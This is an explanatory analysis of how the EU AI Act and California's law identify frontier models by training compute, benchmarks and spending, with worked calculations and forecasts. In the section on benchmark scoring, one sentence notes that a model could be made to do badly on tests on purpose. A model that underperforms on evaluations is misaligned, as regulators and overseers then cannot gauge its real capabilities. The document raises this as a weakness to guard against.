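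The Commission states in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level, so the standard changes over time. It also mentions in its published answers that society may adapt to more advanced models. That is a fair point about some risks, such as software flaws, because companies can patch the ones last year's models could find. It is less convincing for pathogens, since a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. The Commission could keep an older model in the category by designating it, but it would have to do so model by model.

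The compute threshold does not change unless the Commission amends it, which Article 51(3) requires it to do when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, did not change Article 51.

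As the frontier advances, more models exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced. Their makers can rebut the presumption, so an old threshold need not lead to a wrong classification, but each company has to make its case and carry out the duties while it waits. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would fit the definition better, but the threshold would have to rise regularly.

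### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Lawyers disagree about whether a model enters the category merely by being among the most advanced. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they reason, the law would cover a leading model that posed no such risk, perhaps because its guardrails were nearly perfect.

The wording of the Act suggests that high-impact capabilities are enough on their own to classify a model as having systemic risk. Article 51(1) covers a model that meets "any" of its conditions, and having high-impact capabilities is one of them. Under Recital 111, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has such capabilities. The Commission also reads the Act this way. In its published answers, it includes a model in the category if it is "one of the most advanced models at that point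 in time".

Article 52(2) gives Hacker and colleagues some support, though, because it lets a company show that its model, "due to its specific characteristics", presents no systemic risk despite meeting the requirement for notice. The guidelines accept that a model with high-impact capabilities might, in exceptional cases, present no systemic risk. But they reject the example of the guardrails, because a company's safeguards are part of how it fulfils its duties and can't exempt it from them.

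The two readings differ least if high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the category, but the company can get it out by showing that it poses no systemic risk. This interpretation fits both articles and puts the burden of proof on the company. With safeguards excluded, it's hard to think of a leading general-purpose model that would meet that burden.

### Measuring capability without compute

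Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren propose the missing technical test in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre. They combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and compare it with the number for a reference model.

They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most. With each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the result was

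$$\text{Score} = 2.60 \times \text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27 \times \text{GPQA} + 2.30 \times \text{MATH} + 1.98 \times \text{HumanEval} - 5.25.$$

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests. The equation combines these into a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Any model with at least that score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

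Eight of the other models scored higher, led by OpenAI's o3-mini at 3.11, and Mistral Large fell just short at 0.94. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The compute presumption covers that model, which the benchmark test would have excluded.

The outcome depends heavily on the reference model, which Hobbhahn and colleagues chose arbitrarily and would let the regulator decide. If they had used o1-preview, only two of the 33 models would have qualified. Removing any one benchmark changed the ranking little.

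They describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known faults. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from the bottom because it kept reaching the length limit before giving an answer. They also estimated some missing scores. One entry gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a slightly higher mathematics score than o1-preview, which can't be right. A company could also make its model do badly on purpose. They would forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator's own results override the company's.

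The benchmarks are also dated. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that the best models had reached the ceiling on HumanEval, and they recommended replacing such tests every six months. Even perfect marks on all four benchmarks would give a score of only 4.90, which leaves little room to tell today's leading models apart. Newer benchmarks would fix that, but the score still wouldn't measure danger, because it shows how close a model is to the frontier, not whether it can help someone develop a pathogen.

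### ESM3, a borderline case

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. It argues that the Commission should designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. Annex XIII supports this, since it lists biological sequences as a type of input or output for the Commission to consider.

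The Commission can designate ESM3 only if it is a general-purpose model. Qureshi and colleagues point to Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general. They argue that designing proteins, predicting their structure and identifying their function could count as a wide range of distinct tasks. But the guidelines use language generation as a criterion, and ESM3 doesn't use human language. The guidelines also exclude models made only for playing chess or modelling physical systems.

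Its training compute is a further difficulty. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the smallest version, which would be a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk but well above the guidelines' 10<sup>23</sup> for general-purpose models. They also report that its training used 771 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb then gives

$$6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (771 \times 10^{9}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

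The higher figure is probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the developer's filtered service. If so, the version that anyone can download fails the guidelines' compute test as well as their language test.

The evidence of danger is also modest. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers doubt such tools add much to real-world risk. This evidence may justify requiring the developer to test the model, but designating it under the present definition would require a very broad reading of "general-purpose". Amending the Act, as they propose, so that the Commission could also designate models that are not general-purpose would address the problem more directly but take much longer.

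### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company solely for failing to notify it of a model above the threshold.

The Commission and its AI Office, not national authorities, enforce the rules. Kutterer warned in 2024 that supervising advanced models would take substantial resources. Under draft procedural rules, companies would have at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. In urgent cases, the Commission could keep a model off the market based on initial evidence of a breach.

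It is less clear how far these powers reach into a company's own testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the European Commission points out in its published answers that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and it expects discussions with companies to begin at that stage. The guidelines also treat everything a company does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of one lifecycle. The exemption is therefore a weak defence if a version of the tested model is already on sale in the EU, and a stronger one if the company has never released the model or planned to.

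## How well training compute identifies dangerous models

The European Union and California both start from the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is a useful sign of danger only if companies can measure it consistently and it tracks what models can do.

### Calculating training compute

A company can calculate the total from the model or from the chips. The parameter method uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is

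$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by utilisation (the share of that speed they reach in practice) and by time. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second run at 40% utilisation for 30 days, they perform

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

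A month on this cluster just crosses the EU threshold. Reaching California's 10<sup>26</sup> would take about 290 days.

The parameter method can greatly overestimate the training compute of a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the network. Such a model might have a trillion parameters but use 50 billion of them for any one token, and only those 50 billion belong in the formula. With 15 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Using the full trillion parameters gives 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is twenty times too high. The hardware method avoids this mistake but requires the company's utilisation figure, which outsiders rarely know.

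Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method of measuring training compute isn't critical because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth.

### What belongs in the total

Companies and regulators also have to decide which computation to include. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and both the EU and California count compute beyond the main training run. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

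Heim and Koessler would leave later training out of the compute total, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute used in the main run. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model might therefore improve as if its training compute had risen tenfold, while its total would rise by only 1% if later training were counted and not at all if it were left out.

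Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into running the model to produce the attempts. In a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's weights, with specific exclusions allowed. Heim worked on both this study and the earlier paper. The study acknowledges that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

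Synthetic data, which the EU also counts, is harder still to assign. Suppose a company uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write 5 trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 70 billion parameters on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the two stages cost

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{writing: } & 2 \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{12}) = 4.0 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},\\
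\text{training: } & 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{12}) = 2.1 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.
\end{aligned}$$

Writing the text takes nearly twice as much computation as training a model on it. If the company trains five models on the same text, a regulator has to decide whether to count all the computation used to write it toward each model's total.

### The case for compute

The main argument for using compute to identify dangerous models is that it correlates with capability. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. Loss falls fairly predictably as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler argue that this also makes a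 threshold hard to evade, because a company that cuts its training compute will generally get a weaker model.

The other advantages are practical. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. A cloud provider can check how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model. A threshold also spares small developers, since a university group with 100 of the chips in the example above would reach only about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year.

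Both papers recommend using compute only as a first filter. A company whose model is included by mistake then has to do some paperwork and testing, and Heim and Koessler would let it drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

### Cheaper training

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the thresholds' purpose, which is to serve as a first filter that doesn't need to measure risk precisely.

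That reply is weaker against rising algorithmic efficiency, which makes the filter miss more over time. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that the efficiency of training was improving about sixfold a year. An ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations would two years later take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6^{2}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

After about two years and seven months, training an equally capable model would take less than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations, and the model would no longer meet even the European Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. The sixfold figure describes general performance, so the compute needed for a model that can help with a pathogen might fall faster or more slowly.

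Heim and Koessler answer that the change is gradual and that regulators can update the threshold, though they admit that it isn't obvious in which direction. That depends on what the law is meant to cover. A threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year to keep covering a fixed danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but rise about fourfold a year, along with the largest training runs, to keep picking out the most advanced models. After one year, two thresholds that started at the same number would differ by a factor of 24.

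Biden's order described fixed dangers, so its threshold should have fallen. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities calls for a rising one.

Erben and colleagues favour the rising threshold because they think it will become ever harder to track a particular level of capability through compute. An advantage of their approach is that new dangers will usually appear first in the most advanced models, so testing those models could give governments a year or two of warning before small developers can afford to train models with the same abilities. But the threshold wouldn't cover those developers once they caught up.

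### Inference compute and specialised models

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same.

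Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't prove that either caused it. Erben and colleagues also conclude that the link between pre-training compute (the compute used in the main training run) and capability has weakened, but they still consider training compute the best measure available before release. Users have to pay for long reasoning each time, which somewhat limits what a poorly funded attacker can do with it.

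Specialised models pose a different problem because even small ones can be dangerous. Training the downloadable version of the protein-design model ESM3 probably took less than a thousandth of the compute in the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler would rely partly on other laws to regulate such models. That approach made more sense in 2024, when Biden's order still had a separate threshold for models trained on biological sequences. California's law has no such threshold.

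### How many models a fixed threshold covers

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as companies spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They began by estimating how fast the total computing power available for AI grows. One analysis put the growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the record of past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a median estimate of about 4.1-fold a year.

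They then assigned 40% of this computing power to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for running models and for research. They assumed that the largest model each year would use between 5% and 50% of the training compute. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they extended the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute. For each range of sizes, the simulation drew models at random until the compute for that range ran out.

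| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | about 30 | 103–306 | 165 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2 | 45–148 | 81 |

These are counts of released models, and the law would not cover all of them. Some will be available only in China, for example, and some may generate only images or video. The forecast also leaves models out, because it relies on a database of notable models that misses many smaller ones, and it doesn't count modified versions.

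Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. That fits the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine.

The relative threshold is harder to apply, though, because a company planning a training run can compare its total with 10<sup>25</sup> but not with the world's largest run unless someone publishes that figure. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and announce a new threshold each year, but that still wouldn't address older abilities that had come to require little compute.

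### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gave a rare indication of how much compute leading models take. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* says that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. The post also reports a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training as well as the main run.

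The strongest evidence so far against a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is that Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models trained below it. In 2023 the threshold was about five times the leaked estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and it was reasonable to expect the next generation of leading models to pass it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 aren't "frontier models" under California's law, and Biden's order would not have required reports on them either.

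Anthropic is probably still a "frontier developer" under the California law, because training one model above the threshold is enough to qualify. Kaplan wrote "most", so at least one of the company's models may be above it. In a reply to the forum post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, were. But the law would not cover a company that kept all its models just under 10<sup>26</sup>, however capable they were and whatever its revenue.

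The disclosure reveals much less about the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. "Considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup> could mean 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above the threshold, or 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below it. The EU total also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which the reported clarification doesn't cover. The threshold may therefore still cover every leading model, but perhaps not for long. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, matching a model that takes just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations in December 2026 will take under 10<sup>25</sup> by about March 2028.

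California could lower its threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that would roughly double the number of models above it in 2028, from 81 to 165. The true numbers may be lower, since their data include outside estimates of training compute, and Kaplan wrote that such estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Doubling the number seems acceptable for a first filter, especially as the law's revenue test already exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

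Smaller training runs are also harder to check from outside. The post by backslashN raised this as a problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. The example cluster of 10,000 chips could train a model of this size in under ten months, and governments would have to monitor many more clusters of that size than of the largest size.

### Alternatives to training compute

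Each of the main alternatives corrects some fault of compute, but most of them give an answer later or measure something further from danger.

| Measure | What it shows | When a company knows it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of training | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Better methods, inference compute, small specialised models |
| Capability tests | Whether a model can do particular dangerous tasks | During or after training | Skills that testers don't look for or fail to bring out |
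| Number of users | How widely people rely on a model | After release | Severe harm by a single user |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text | During the main training run | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Developer's spending | The resources of the company | Before it trains a particular model | Dangerous models from small companies |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the dangers the laws address. They would catch the hypothetical pathogen model if someone tested it for biology, but they come too late to serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users, because a widely used model can do more damage when it fails, although the pathogen model would need only one malicious user to be dangerous.

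In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so it would register some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they find software flaws. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), companies also measure loss on their own data and in their own units. A law therefore could not set one number for everyone until companies agreed on a common test.

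"Effective compute" would adjust the count of training operations for more efficient methods. If a company's methods are six times as efficient as those of a reference year, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations count as 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. The company would have to show a regulator how efficient its methods were, and would have a reason to understate their efficiency.

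The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definitions. By law, it must favour tests that a company can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, according to the department. Compute meets these criteria better than capability tests do, and a rule based on what a company spends would also meet them.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating large AI developers as companies. Such rules would also cover how a developer protects and uses models it hasn't released. A Michigan bill takes a similar approach. It has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

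A spending test would easily cover Anthropic. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by You. At the 2023 estimate of $100 million for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that sum would pay for about a hundred such runs. Most Claude models have modest training compute totals compared with this budget, which is a good reason to look at the company as well as the model.

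Spending is a poor way to identify small developers of dangerous models, however. At the same 2023 price, the pathogen model would cost about $6 million to train. That exceeds Michigan's threshold for a single model, but the bill still wouldn't cover a start-up that spent $20 million a year.
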